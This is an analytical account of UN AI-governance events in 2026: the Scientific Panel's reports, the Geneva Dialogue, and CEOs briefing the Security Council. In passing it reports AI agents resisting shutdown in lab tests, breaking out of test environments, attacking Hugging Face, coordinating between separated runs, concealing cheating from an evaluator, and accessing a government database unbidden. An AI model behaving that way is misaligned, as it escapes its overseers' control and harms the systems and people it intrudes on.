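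It is hard to say how much the campaign contributed to the leaders' call. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026) argued that rapid progress on global rules might become politically possible only after a crisis. The call followed a summer in which AI models broke into real systems, and it came ten days after Amodei and Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development. Either the break-ins or that agreement would explain the timing better than the campaign's petition, which was by then a year old.

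The appeal had therefore been repeated but not adopted. Bengio had put it before the Security Council, and in September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was pressing for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres asked states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. Even if states met that deadline, the framework could arrive almost eleven months after the red lines were supposed to be in force.

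## July 2026: the scientific panel and the Geneva dialogue on AI governance

In July 2026 Guterres could cite a new authority, a panel of 40 experts whom the General Assembly had appointed to study AI. "The science is here," he said when their first report came out on 1 July, according to UN News. "We can no longer say we did not know." He had relied on developers' warnings in 2023 and mostly on his own judgement in 2024 and 2025.

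### How the Assembly set up the two bodies

The UN General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in a 2025 resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. The Panel reviews existing research and publishes a yearly report, plus shorter thematic briefs when it sees a need. These must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can describe a danger and how other industries handle similar ones, but it cannot tell governments which rule to adopt. Governments discuss that at the Dialogue. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI.

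The Secretary-General invites applications and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints to the panel for three years. They serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026) reports that there were more than 2,600 candidates from 140 countries. *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Oweke) says that the resolution excludes UN employees but not employees of AI companies, and that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms.

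Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. Those countries wanted governments to have some influence over the Panel's administration and more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed giving governments any way to influence the Panel. Nearly everyone wanted to limit the technology companies' involvement. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they settled for a vague text and left the Panel to write its own procedures. That vagueness helps explain why the Assembly could adopt the resolution without a vote.

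### What the first report found

The Panel's members took up their posts in February and wrote the report in about a month and a half. Maria Ressa, who launched the red lines appeal in 2025, co-chairs the Panel with Yoshua Bengio. At the launch, she called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because people from 37 countries had to agree on them (transcribed in the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*). She also called them the minimum that all members agreed on. That was a slight exaggeration, since the report describes only a broad consensus and members are not expected to endorse every point.

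In the report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warns that AI's capabilities are improving faster than methods for managing its risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It describes two main routes to catastrophe:

- **Misuse.** Advanced systems may let people with little expertise do serious harm, for example through cyberattacks or biotechnology.
- **Loss of control.** There are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

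The Panel does not attach a probability to the warning. It also lists questions that scientists cannot yet answer with confidence, including how much AI increases the risk of biological and chemical attacks by non-state groups.

The panel also reported an estimate that the length of the software tasks leading systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. It found that the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent, and that most countries, including many rich ones, lacked the expertise to assess a frontier model.

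Governments need evidence before they make large decisions, but it may arrive too late for them to act. The Panel calls this an evidence dilemma. Guterres made a similar precautionary argument in September, but the Panel's version does not depend on trusting any developer.

The Panel did not fully follow its ban on making recommendations. In its report, it says the "most urgent governance shift required" is from policing individual pieces of content to regulating the systems that spread them. It also calls a UN-based platform a promising place for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists.

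The co-chairs were stricter on frontier models. In June the American government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and they had become available again only the night before the launch. A reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations were not the Panel's role, and later that they would make its work "very politicized". This is a sensible way to protect the evidence, but it meant the UN's experts gave no advice on a question the American government had just dealt with alone.

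### How much of the evidence comes from the companies

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI acknowledges its dependence on developers. It reports that companies largely design the methods for testing their own systems, and that government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. Without independent testing like that required for medicines and aircraft, confidence in a model's safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Some companies had begun to hold back models that exceeded certain risk thresholds, but they set those thresholds themselves and no outsider verified them.

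A week after the launch, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) objected that the Panel had relied on the kind of evidence it criticised. The paper said the Panel's claims about AI's capabilities rested heavily on figures from developers or people close to them, and that the Panel did not explain how it corrected for this.

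The objection is partly right. The Panel's main charts of AI progress use measurements by METR and Epoch AI, two research organisations that do not build frontier models. These measurements are better evidence than a company's own scores. But the report also says that AI reportedly writes 75 per cent of developers' new code, a figure outsiders cannot easily check. It matters because it supports the fear that AI will speed up its own development.

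Tucker and colleagues also wanted the Panel to publish each member's interests and how much its donors, Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, had given. The critics did not allege that anyone had captured the Panel. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had sat on the advisory body that recommended creating the Panel.

### The brief on loss of control

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September. This was the day before Guterres addressed the Assembly and two days before Bengio briefed the Security Council. The brief examines one case, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. It adds to the earlier accounts that between May and July the agents communicated between test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, and that they tried to hide their cheating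 from an evaluator.

Researchers had long thought that loss of control would require a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Bengio said that all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory", according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

The Panel offers two explanations, which call for different responses. The simpler one is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, in which case better security would do much to prevent a repeat. The more serious one is that the way developers now train agents can give them aims that nobody intended, so that they break safety rules on purpose and cover their tracks. If so, better security may work only until agents are capable enough to plan around it. The brief gives no probability or date for a severe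 loss of control, but it does not treat this uncertainty as a sign that future systems will stay controllable.

Its evidence comes from disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research. The two companies supplied much of this evidence, but Hugging Face was the victim and had little reason to protect OpenAI's reputation. Still, much of the activity took place on OpenAI's systems, where outsiders could see only what OpenAI disclosed or let them examine.

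The Panel adds that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. The next day, Guterres asked governments to share information, and the Panel's point is a stronger reason to do so than some developers' worries. But the Panel released the brief as an unedited advance version, and Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

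### Guterres in Geneva and Shanghai

Guterres opened the Global Dialogue on 6 July by saying that nobody, "including the people building it", could keep up with AI. He then attributed three warnings to "the science": that AI was advancing too fast for institutions, that a few companies and countries held too much power over it, and that people could no longer easily tell truth from fabrication.

Guterres told delegates that the Panel's members were independent of "any Government, any company, any institution". Members are supposed to act independently, but four of them work for technology firms. Guterres left out the Panel's most alarming language. He did not mention catastrophe, and he came closest to mentioning loss of control when he said that institutions "are not ready for machines that decide".

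In Geneva in July, Guterres described AI developers as unable to keep up with their own products, which was a reason not to leave safety to the companies. He did not say that they had warned anyone, and his claim did not depend on whether they were worried. In September he cited their warnings as evidence, so his listeners had to trust the developers' judgement enough to act on it. The two descriptions are compatible, since developers who have fallen behind may be the first to notice. But a government that took the July description seriously would want someone other than the developers to assess how large the danger was.

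The remedies also differ between the two versions. In July Guterres addressed deployment and asked for tests before release, as with medicines and toys. He proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge, under which companies would not offer children a system without child-specific tests and independent oversight. He also wanted common methods for evaluating frontier systems. None of this required slower development. In September he addressed the race to build more capable systems and asked for pacing.

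Guterres could have cited the developers' warnings in July, since Anthropic had said a month earlier that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. But the co-chairs were about to present the Panel's first report to the Dialogue, and he had good reason to keep attention on its findings. By September, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay had made the developers' warnings much harder to ignore.

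On 17 July Guterres spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The text of his speech, in UN India's *Technology that will shape the future of humanity must be shaped by all humanity* (2026), contains no warning from developers and mentions the Panel only in passing. He made safety his second priority, after help for developing countries, although it had been his first in Geneva. He said that neither a handful of countries nor a handful of companies could govern AI.

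He also called China's open-source strategy "an enormous global success". His own Panel had been more cautious. In its report, it praised open models because poorer countries can adapt them, but it also said that the models' developers have almost no way to prevent misuse. Guterres seems to have chosen his arguments to suit his hosts in Shanghai, where a warning mainly from American companies might not have helped him.

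### What the Dialogue produced

The Geneva meeting was "not intended to forge a treaty", GDN Online reported. The Assembly had allotted it up to two days a year to discuss cooperation and exchange experience, but had not authorized it to negotiate binding rules. Its formal product is a summary by two co-chairs, who in 2026 were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The co-chairs of the 2027 session must also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. The 2025 resolution would probably not have passed by consensus if it had included a mandate to negotiate a treaty, given how firmly the United States rejected global governance of AI in the Security Council a month later.

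Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended the Geneva dialogue, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres had spoken of 193 nations stepping through the door together. CADE lists the recurring themes as unequal access to AI, capacity and infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation. It does not list loss of control.

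The consultations before the meeting help explain this. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that they drew more than 1,500 written submissions and that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. The governments Guterres had to persuade therefore gave safety a lower priority than companies, researchers and campaigners did.

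Support for the Dialogue was broad, but governments wanted different things from it. The European Union asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Mohamed Al Menfi, the head of Libya's Presidential Council, wanted African states to have a larger role in designing the rules. Georgia's president, Mikheil Kavelashvili, called for robust international law against a "new digital tyranny".

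The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to the meeting, where she spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. But the United States and China were both putting more effort into forums of their own. In June, the United States had gathered 34 other countries behind a statement in favour of AI growth. Later in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed.

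Tanner and colleagues also summarise a discussion among policy experts later that month. Several thought the Dialogue had gone fairly well, and some called it the first real opportunity for developing countries to shape global AI governance. Others found it abstract and pointed out that the Assembly had authorised only one more session. The Dialogue had kept AI on the UN's agenda but had not committed any government to a new rule.

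### What scientists and executives can each offer

The Panel can compare evidence from several companies and identify gaps in it. It has members from China, Russia and the United States, so a government that distrusts American executives has less reason to dismiss its findings. The Panel also has no product to sell, although its critics are right that published declarations of interest would make this easier to believe.

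Executives know about systems that nobody outside their companies has used, and they can speak sooner than the Panel. The Panel's report had figures only up to May, and its example of AI resisting shutdown came from laboratories. OpenAI's agents were breaking into real systems between May and July, but the Panel could not publish its analysis until September.

An executive can also propose a remedy and begin to carry it out. Amodei was free to call for a speed limit and to delay his own company's next model, but the Panel is not allowed to recommend pacing, even if all 40 members favour it. Governments can ask the Panel to check whether an executive's warning is well founded, but for unreleased models the Panel will usually need evidence that only the company can provide.

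## 23 September 2026: AI chief executives before the Security Council

The day after Guterres told the General Assembly that AI developers were sounding the alarm, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed the Security Council. Britain's foreign secretary replied that governments could not ignore them "because they are right". The American representative said that worries about controlling AI were no reason for new global rules.

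### Why France called the meeting

France used its Council presidency in September to convene a briefing for ministers, chaired by its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. France first had to show that AI safety was the Council's business, which Russia had disputed since 2023. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports France's argument that AI makes dual-use expertise, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. A small group that can get such knowledge from a chatbot may be able to threaten a whole country, and the Council has dealt with that kind of threat since it passed resolution 1540 in 2004.

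This argument covers misuse better than loss of control, where nobody intends an attack. An announcement on the day of the meeting helped extend it to loss of control. Australia's prime minister disclosed that an agent from the American company OpenAI had accessed a government database of health statistics, apparently without anyone ordering it to. Australia is an American ally, but if the agent had got into a Chinese or Russian ministry instead, that government could easily have mistaken it for an American attack.

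The Council had never before held a meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the research organisation Security Council Report, which Stanciuc (2026) cites in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Its three earlier formal meetings on AI had covered topics from deepfakes to development aid. Members had also discussed AI at Arria-formula meetings, which are informal and outside the official agenda. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists one on hate speech and disinformation in December 2023 and another on safe and trustworthy AI in April 2025. France organised the second with Greece and South Korea, so its interest in the subject predated the incidents of summer 2026.

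The format was also narrower than in 2025, when the meeting was an open debate, in which countries outside the Council can speak. The 2026 meeting was a briefing, where normally only the fifteen members and their invited experts speak, so most of the governments Guterres had addressed the day before did not get to speak.

The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) gives the speaking order that a French official announced: Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the last two by video. Guterres, who had briefed the Council at all three earlier formal meetings, was not on the list. Unlike Jack Clark of Anthropic and Yann LeCun of Meta, the two developers who had spoken at those meetings, Altman and Amodei ran their companies, so they could make promises on their companies' behalf.

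Altman's appearance had been public knowledge since the week before, so the 22 September address cannot have prompted the invitation. Guterres and the French government were responding to the same events.

### Bengio's case against the companies

Bengio, an academic, told the ambassadors that the companies building the most powerful systems "admit their products pose catastrophic risks, yet offer no convincing technical solutions". Guterres had presented the developers as experts whom governments should heed, but Bengio treated their warnings more as an admission that gave governments a reason to restrain the companies.

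He said that AI agents had broken out of their test environments that summer, worked together to attack other computers and altered their answers so that nobody would notice they had cheated. A person who did the same, he said, would be committing crimes. The comparison conveys how serious the acts were but leaves open who should answer for them. Criminal liability usually depends on what a person intended, and no court can try an AI agent. The practical question is how far the company that ran the agents is liable.

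Bengio acknowledged that many people suspected a marketing stunt, but said that independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes his conclusion that "the dangers are real and imminent". The incidents are good evidence that the dangers are real. The claim that they are imminent is a forecast, and it goes further than the Scientific Panel's brief on loss of control, published two days earlier, which gave no date for a severe case.

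Bengio also rejected the companies' explanation that they keep going because they are trapped in a race. He said the race "is not a law of nature" and that the companies had chosen it. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said.

Both accounts are partly true. A company can slow down by itself, as Anthropic did two months later when it delayed the next stage of its work by some weeks. But a delay sets the company back relative to its rivals, so voluntary delays are likely to be short. If the race were purely a trap, governments would help the companies by imposing a common limit. If it is a choice, some companies may resist the limit, and governments will need the power to enforce it. Governments therefore have more to do if Bengio is right, even though the companies are more to blame.

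His proposed remedies reflect this. According to Stanciuc, he called for licensing of frontier AI. Under licensing, a company must satisfy a regulator before it goes ahead, whereas a requirement only to report tests would let it proceed whatever they showed. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) adds that he wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way of reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

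A reporting system cannot work without a common definition of an incident. A company may count an agent breaking into someone else's computers as an incident, but not a failed attempt. If countries counted differently, they could not tell whether such events were becoming more common.

In July Bengio had declined to say whether the world needed a body to examine models before release, because the Panel he co-chairs may not make recommendations. He was free to make them as an individual, but reports of the meeting identified him as the Panel's co-chair. A government that dislikes licensing could now treat the Panel's findings as part of a campaign for licensing.

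### Altman and the evidence of safety

Altman told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). This fear is broader than losing control of one system, because people could still be able to switch off every model yet depend on AI for so many decisions that they no longer controlled events. His first principle for governing AI, that people must remain at the centre of decisions about it, would apply to both dangers.

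In his most specific commitment, Altman wanted companies to hold off building a system until they have strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe, according to Xinhua. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also said no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable.

These are two different standards. Nobody can prove that a frontier model carries no risk of catastrophe, just as no aircraft maker can prove that a new plane will never crash, so a company that took the second standard literally would have to stop. The first can be met in principle, but it permits some risk and depends on who judges the evidence. If Bengio was right that the companies have no convincing technical solutions, even the first standard would forbid them to build more powerful systems for now. Altman presumably thought OpenAI could produce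 the evidence. A regulator would have to settle that disagreement before it could apply Altman's rule.

Altman said that AI could not be democratic if "labs in San Francisco alone" made the biggest decisions about it. He wanted democratic processes and accountable governments to shape those decisions. The government with the most authority over OpenAI is the American one, which was elected and opposed international rules, as President Trump had told the Assembly the day before. Altman was therefore asking the world for cooperation that his own government did not want.

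He also reminded the Council that "countries who compete and don't always like each other very much" had sometimes worked together when a powerful new technology appeared. Guterres had said much the same about the nuclear powers.

Altman's requests for international action, as Xinhua lists them, were modest:

- common standards for measuring what frontier systems can do and for assessing their risks;
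- accurate and rapid systems for reporting and classifying AI incidents;
- secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, can share emerging threats.

In 2023 Altman and his co-founders said the most powerful AI projects would eventually need an international authority able to inspect and restrict them. Xinhua's list includes no such authority. By Altman's account the danger had grown since then, yet he asked less of the UN. One explanation is that he was asking for what the American government might tolerate. Another is that OpenAI had less to lose from an inspectorate in 2023, when the systems it would inspect did not yet exist.

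### Amodei's three proposals

Amodei said that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, reports that Amodei called it the top global security issue. Amodei began with the same two dangers as the Scientific Panel, misuse and loss of control, and gave biological weapons as an example of misuse.

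He also spoke of benefits, citing Anthropic's newly announced discovery of a molecular machine that he thought might be a new gene-editing mechanism, with possible uses in gene therapy. The example illustrates France's point about dual-use knowledge, because a system that can find new ways to alter genes for medicine may also help someone alter a virus.

He put forward three kinds of agreement:

1. Narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.
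2. Systems of evaluation and verification, so that states can assess what frontier models are able to do and check whether others are keeping their commitments.
3. Common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying other countries of incidents that matter to global security.

The ban would add little to what governments have already promised each other. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop such weapons by any method, including with AI. But it has no inspectors, and it binds states, not companies or terrorist groups. A new agreement would be useful mainly if it required governments to make developers test their models and block this kind of help.

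The Security Council could have imposed that duty itself by spelling out what resolution 1540, which covers biological weapons, means for AI models. Of the briefers' proposals, this was probably the one the Council was best equipped to adopt. It would have been compatible with the American objection to new global structures, because national governments would have enforced it.

Verification is far more difficult because each country would have to let outsiders learn something about its best models, and rivals would most like to know how good those models are. Testing standards are easier to agree on because two countries can use the same test without showing each other the results. But a country that keeps its results private cannot reassure others, which limits what the standards achieve.

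Amodei is the executive most closely associated with pacing, but in Xinhua's account he asked governments for tests, checks and notifications and did not propose to the Council the speed limit on self-improving AI that he had suggested in his essay. The measures he requested would not slow AI development by themselves. They could make pacing possible later, because countries would need a shared way to measure capabilities before agreeing on how fast those should grow.

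### Delangue's different warning

Delangue came to the Council as the head of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked. Stanciuc reports that the company went through its own records and counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Delangue concluded that companies should not keep increasingly capable systems entirely behind closed doors, and he suggested that the law should make them share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what agents did.

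Full traces would help other companies recognise a similar attack early, but they can also contain a working method of attack, or passwords and personal data that the agent found. Altman's secure channels would reduce this risk by admitting only governments, infrastructure operators and experts, but then most people who run ordinary websites would learn nothing. Security researchers have long handled the same conflict by telling the affected company first and publishing after it has repaired the flaw. The two proposals could be combined in that way.

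The larger difference was over what people should fear. Delangue said the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", Xinhua reports. He meant that attackers could have better AI than defenders, and that a handful of companies or countries could have far better AI than everybody else. He wanted more open-source tools to spread capability and control more widely. He also warned against narratives based on fear, saying that science-fiction imagery and language that describes machines as if they had human motives could frighten the public and should not drive decisions.

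Barrot, who chaired the meeting, compared the state of AI to HAL 9000, the computer that turns against its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Like the other executives, Delangue had a commercial interest in what he recommended, because Hugging Face hosts open models and gains if more people use them. His remedy also conflicts with Amodei's first proposal, because nobody can recall an open model if it turns out to be good at designing pathogens. But defenders can run an open model on their own machines without waiting for a frontier company to grant them access.

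Delangue's testimony complicates Guterres's sentence from the day before. Delangue was alarmed too. 尚 and 谭 (2026) write in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua, that all four speakers thought rapid progress in AI brought risks and regulatory challenges. But a government that acted on Delangue's warning would spread powerful models more widely, while acting on Amodei's might require it to restrict access to some of them.

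The four nearly agreed on the need to share safety information. Bengio wanted a shared mechanism for reporting incidents, Altman wanted rapid reporting, Amodei wanted countries to notify each other, and Delangue wanted global disclosure standards. Guterres had asked for much the same thing when he urged the leading countries to share information on safety risks. Even the United States, which had offered China a notification mechanism that week, accepted the principle between two governments, and the dispute was over who else should be told.

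### Governments that accepted the warning and the remedy

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, made the most use of the executives' testimony. He said they were warning "in stark terms" that governments could not rely on the companies to prevent a disaster. He reached the same conclusion as Guterres and said Britain would seek a single set of global standards through the G20, the group of large economies.

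Guterres had told reporters only that the world must not ignore the developers. Miliband went further and said they were right, a claim that needs more support. Britain is one of the few countries that could provide it, because it has had its own institute for testing frontier models since 2023. But in the remarks ABC News quotes, Miliband relies only on the executives' authority.

Miliband also picked out the easiest part of the testimony to believe, that competition pushes AI companies to take risks. Executives know whether this is true of their own companies, though they may be poor judges of whether AI will destroy the world. According to 尚 and 谭, Miliband asked for transparency from AI companies and better protection against accidents, and argued that countries would get the full benefits of AI only once regulation was in place. With this he answered the usual complaint that safety rules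 hold back growth, though he would have to show that the rules increase public trust enough to outweigh the delays they cause.

This is the clearest case in the Security Council's four meetings on AI of a government adopting Guterres's argument, though he may not have persuaded Britain. Miliband had just heard the executives and could have reached the same conclusion on his own, and Britain had taken an interest in frontier AI since it hosted the Bletchley summit in 2023.

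Barrot relied less on who was speaking. He compared AI with nuclear technology and said the international community must now regulate it, as it had regulated the atom, to "make the most of its potential and avoid the worst". 尚 and 谭 report that he also said the development of AI capabilities must keep in step with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. This is almost exactly how Guterres had put the idea of pacing, and no other government in their report came as close. Barrot wanted countries to write the rules together within the UN and to set up a global mechanism for governing AI.

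The history of atomic regulation partly supports Barrot's comparison, but it also shows how slowly governments can act. The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, created a commission to bring atomic energy under control. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a plan, and the International Atomic Energy Agency did not open until 1957. By then three countries had the bomb, and France tested its own in 1960. Governments regulated atomic technology while racing to acquire it, which is close to what President Macron had proposed for AI the day before.

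Liberia, one of the Council's ten elected members, also took the warning seriously. Its ambassador, Lewis Brown, said the same week that "we must not allow the cost of today's hesitation to become tomorrow's catastrophe". This precautionary argument suits a country that could suffer from an AI disaster but has no developer of its own to restrain. The Associated Press does not report which measures he had in mind, so his remark is better read as accepting the warning than as endorsing the executives' proposals.

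Many governments meant something else by "control". President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine, which is not on the Council, told the Assembly that AI might soon begin to decide what happens on the battlefield. He was talking about weapons that work as their makers intend. Testing standards for frontier models would not help him much, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face would not have been stopped by a ban on autonomous weapons.

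### Governments that accepted the warning but wanted something else

Russia's deputy ambassador said that the first step in reducing the risks was to make sure that people control what AI does. In 2023 his government had called the link between AI and international security artificial, so its position had shifted somewhat. But he wanted each state to decide on its own controls, and he said any international dialogue must be between governments and based on consensus. Consensus would let a single country block a rule. National controls also do little for a country whose computers are attacked by an AI agent from abroad, because preventing the attack depends on another country's controls.

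China's position is the hardest to classify. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for equal weight on development and security, and The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that China supported shared global governance. These views sound close to France's, but the passages ABC News quotes are mainly about American power. Fu said every country should be free to choose its own AI technology and warned countries not to form a "petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology. He also accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony" and asked countries to promote open-source models instead.

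Fu did not name Amodei in the reported remarks, but Amodei's plan for democracies to coordinate among themselves fits the description of a clique.

Open models address China's complaint about hegemony, because a country that downloads one no longer depends on a foreign supplier. But they don't address the warning about loss of control, because a government that wants to slow or stop a dangerous system has to know who is running it, and open release makes that harder. Delangue had recommended open source a few minutes earlier for similar reasons, so Fu could cite the head of an American company who agreed with him. When the Council invites several developers, each member can choose which one to believe.

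### The American refusal

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control did not justify a pause in AI development or a "new global governance structure". He added that the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits of AI. This offer would give them access to American products but no say in the rules for making them.

The first half of his sentence was about a pause, which neither Altman nor Amodei is reported to have requested from the Council and which Amodei had ruled out in his essay. In the second half he did respond to them, at least in part, because common standards and verification would probably require some new arrangement between countries to write the standards and check compliance. Kratsios did not reject all talks. The Center on International Cooperation quotes him as saying that international dialogue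 "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

A year earlier he had dismissed "so-called 'existential risks'" as an ideological fixation, but his reported words in 2026 don't repeat this. Repeating it would have been awkward when the heads of two of America's most important AI companies were describing those risks to the same meeting, and politeness may be the whole explanation. The United States came closest of the members to rejecting both the warning and the remedy, but it rejected only the remedy and did not respond to the warning.

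That position is defensible. A government could believe that AI is dangerous but prefer to handle the danger at home because it thinks a global body would be slow, or that rivals would use it to spy on American companies. To be convincing, it would have to say what it was doing at home. The refusal also exposes a weakness in Guterres's approach. He had hoped that governments would listen to developers more readily than to the UN, but the government with the closest ties to these developers heard their testimony directly and still said no.

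### What the meeting adopted

The reports of the meeting mention no resolution or agreed statement. A briefing can end without either. The American position made a text on global standards almost impossible, because the United States could have vetoed a resolution and a statement by the Council's president needs the agreement of all fifteen members.

The briefing therefore put a more precise subject on the Council's agenda and gave Britain an occasion to repeat the developers' argument. Altman also publicly promised that OpenAI would slow down and committed to his rule about strong evidence, but the Council has no means of checking whether he keeps either promise.

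On 24 November, Guterres returned to the Council for a debate on technology and conflict resolution, and again asked for common baselines and verification methods. This time, according to Xinhua, he spoke of the developers as people whom governments must hold to account. He said people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments "acted to hold their makers to account".

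## What governments said and did from September to December 2026

President Trump answered Guterres from the same podium on the same day. He had already dismissed the warnings that Guterres relied on, and he now rejected any international control of AI. Over the next two months, however, his government agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents and, according to the US government, to keep people involved in military decisions. The two governments made these agreements outside the UN.

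### Trump's reasons

On 13 September, the day after Amodei published his essay, reporters asked Trump at his golf course in Ireland whether the AI industry should slow down or face more regulation. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, Trump blamed "very negative forces" for talking about "things that won't happen". He added that "we could put guardrails" but did not say which.

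Trump was harsher on Truth Social. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he called the existential threat a "hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard AI needed was a president with a high IQ. He also singled out Amodei and mentioned his government's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, which gave executives a new reason to keep quiet about any worries.

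Before Guterres made his appeal to the UN, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a petition asking the American government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", The Times of Israel reports. So when Trump refused to slow AI down, he was also turning down a request from part of his own country's industry. He did have the support of Jensen Huang, who called the fears overblown. Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips most developers use to train their models.

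Trump's main reason in his address of 22 September was the race with China. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said, as Moyo quotes him. He used "superintelligence" to mean AI in general because he thought the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. If a lead in AI gives a country a lasting advantage, a slowdown that China secretly ignored would badly hurt the United States, and Guterres had complained that voluntary pauses could not be verified. But the argument assumes that the winner can control what it has built, which the alarmed developers doubt.

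Trump also pointed to AI's benefits, refusing to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Kovac's *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (2026). Delay does harm people who have to wait for a new medicine or a better job. The amount of harm depends on how long the delay lasts, and Trump did not distinguish between a few weeks of extra testing and a halt of several years.

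Trump's distrust of global bodies predates the AI debate. He has twice taken the United States out of the Paris Agreement on climate change. Countries without a frontier AI company far outnumber those with one in the General Assembly, so an American president might object to the Assembly writing the rules regardless of how dangerous he thought AI was.

Trump's weakest argument was his comparison with climate change. He described AI's critics as "the very same people" who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. As Kovac points out, Trump was wrong to call climate change a hoax. He was also wrong about who the critics were, because the warnings Guterres cited came from people who build AI. Trump knew that at least one of them ran an AI company, since he had attacked Amodei by name.

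On AI, Trump told the Assembly that "we have to be careful" and, Global Times reports, that his government would watch the technology closely. In June it had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models temporarily, and in early August it had introduced a voluntary security review of advanced models before release, although The Times of Israel found the terms unclear. His government was therefore willing to restrain an AI company when it chose to, but in New York it refused to give other countries a say.

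### What Lula, Macron and Lee argued from

President Lula of Brazil attacked the companies on different grounds. According to Global Times, he complained that a handful of technology firms were bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel. His objection concerns who has the right to decide, so it would apply even if the firms were making good decisions. The heads of three AI companies spoke to the Security Council the next day, which partly answers his complaint. But they spoke at France's invitation and had no obligation to give the Panel the evidence it lacked.

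President Macron of France said that every region should have its own computing power, language models and AI industry, and should be able to audit the models it uses "rather than depend on a handful of private actors". A country with that ability could check for itself whether an executive's warning or reassurance was justified. Macron's plan would make pacing harder, though, because an agreement to slow down would have to include frontier developers in more regions. He wanted closer international cooperation mainly in sensitive areas such as defence, space and cybersecurity.

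President Lee of South Korea concentrated on who would benefit from AI, though a year earlier he had cited experts' fears for humanity. He said AI could bring new prosperity but would deepen inequality "unless we are properly prepared for it". The AI hub he announced is supposed to bring development banks, companies and universities together to work on problems such as health and food security.

In Global Times' report, none of the three cited the developers' warnings or made an argument that depended on them. Lula and Macron would probably have found it awkward to cite them, since they were asking other governments to rely less on the same companies.

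### The leaders who did cite executives

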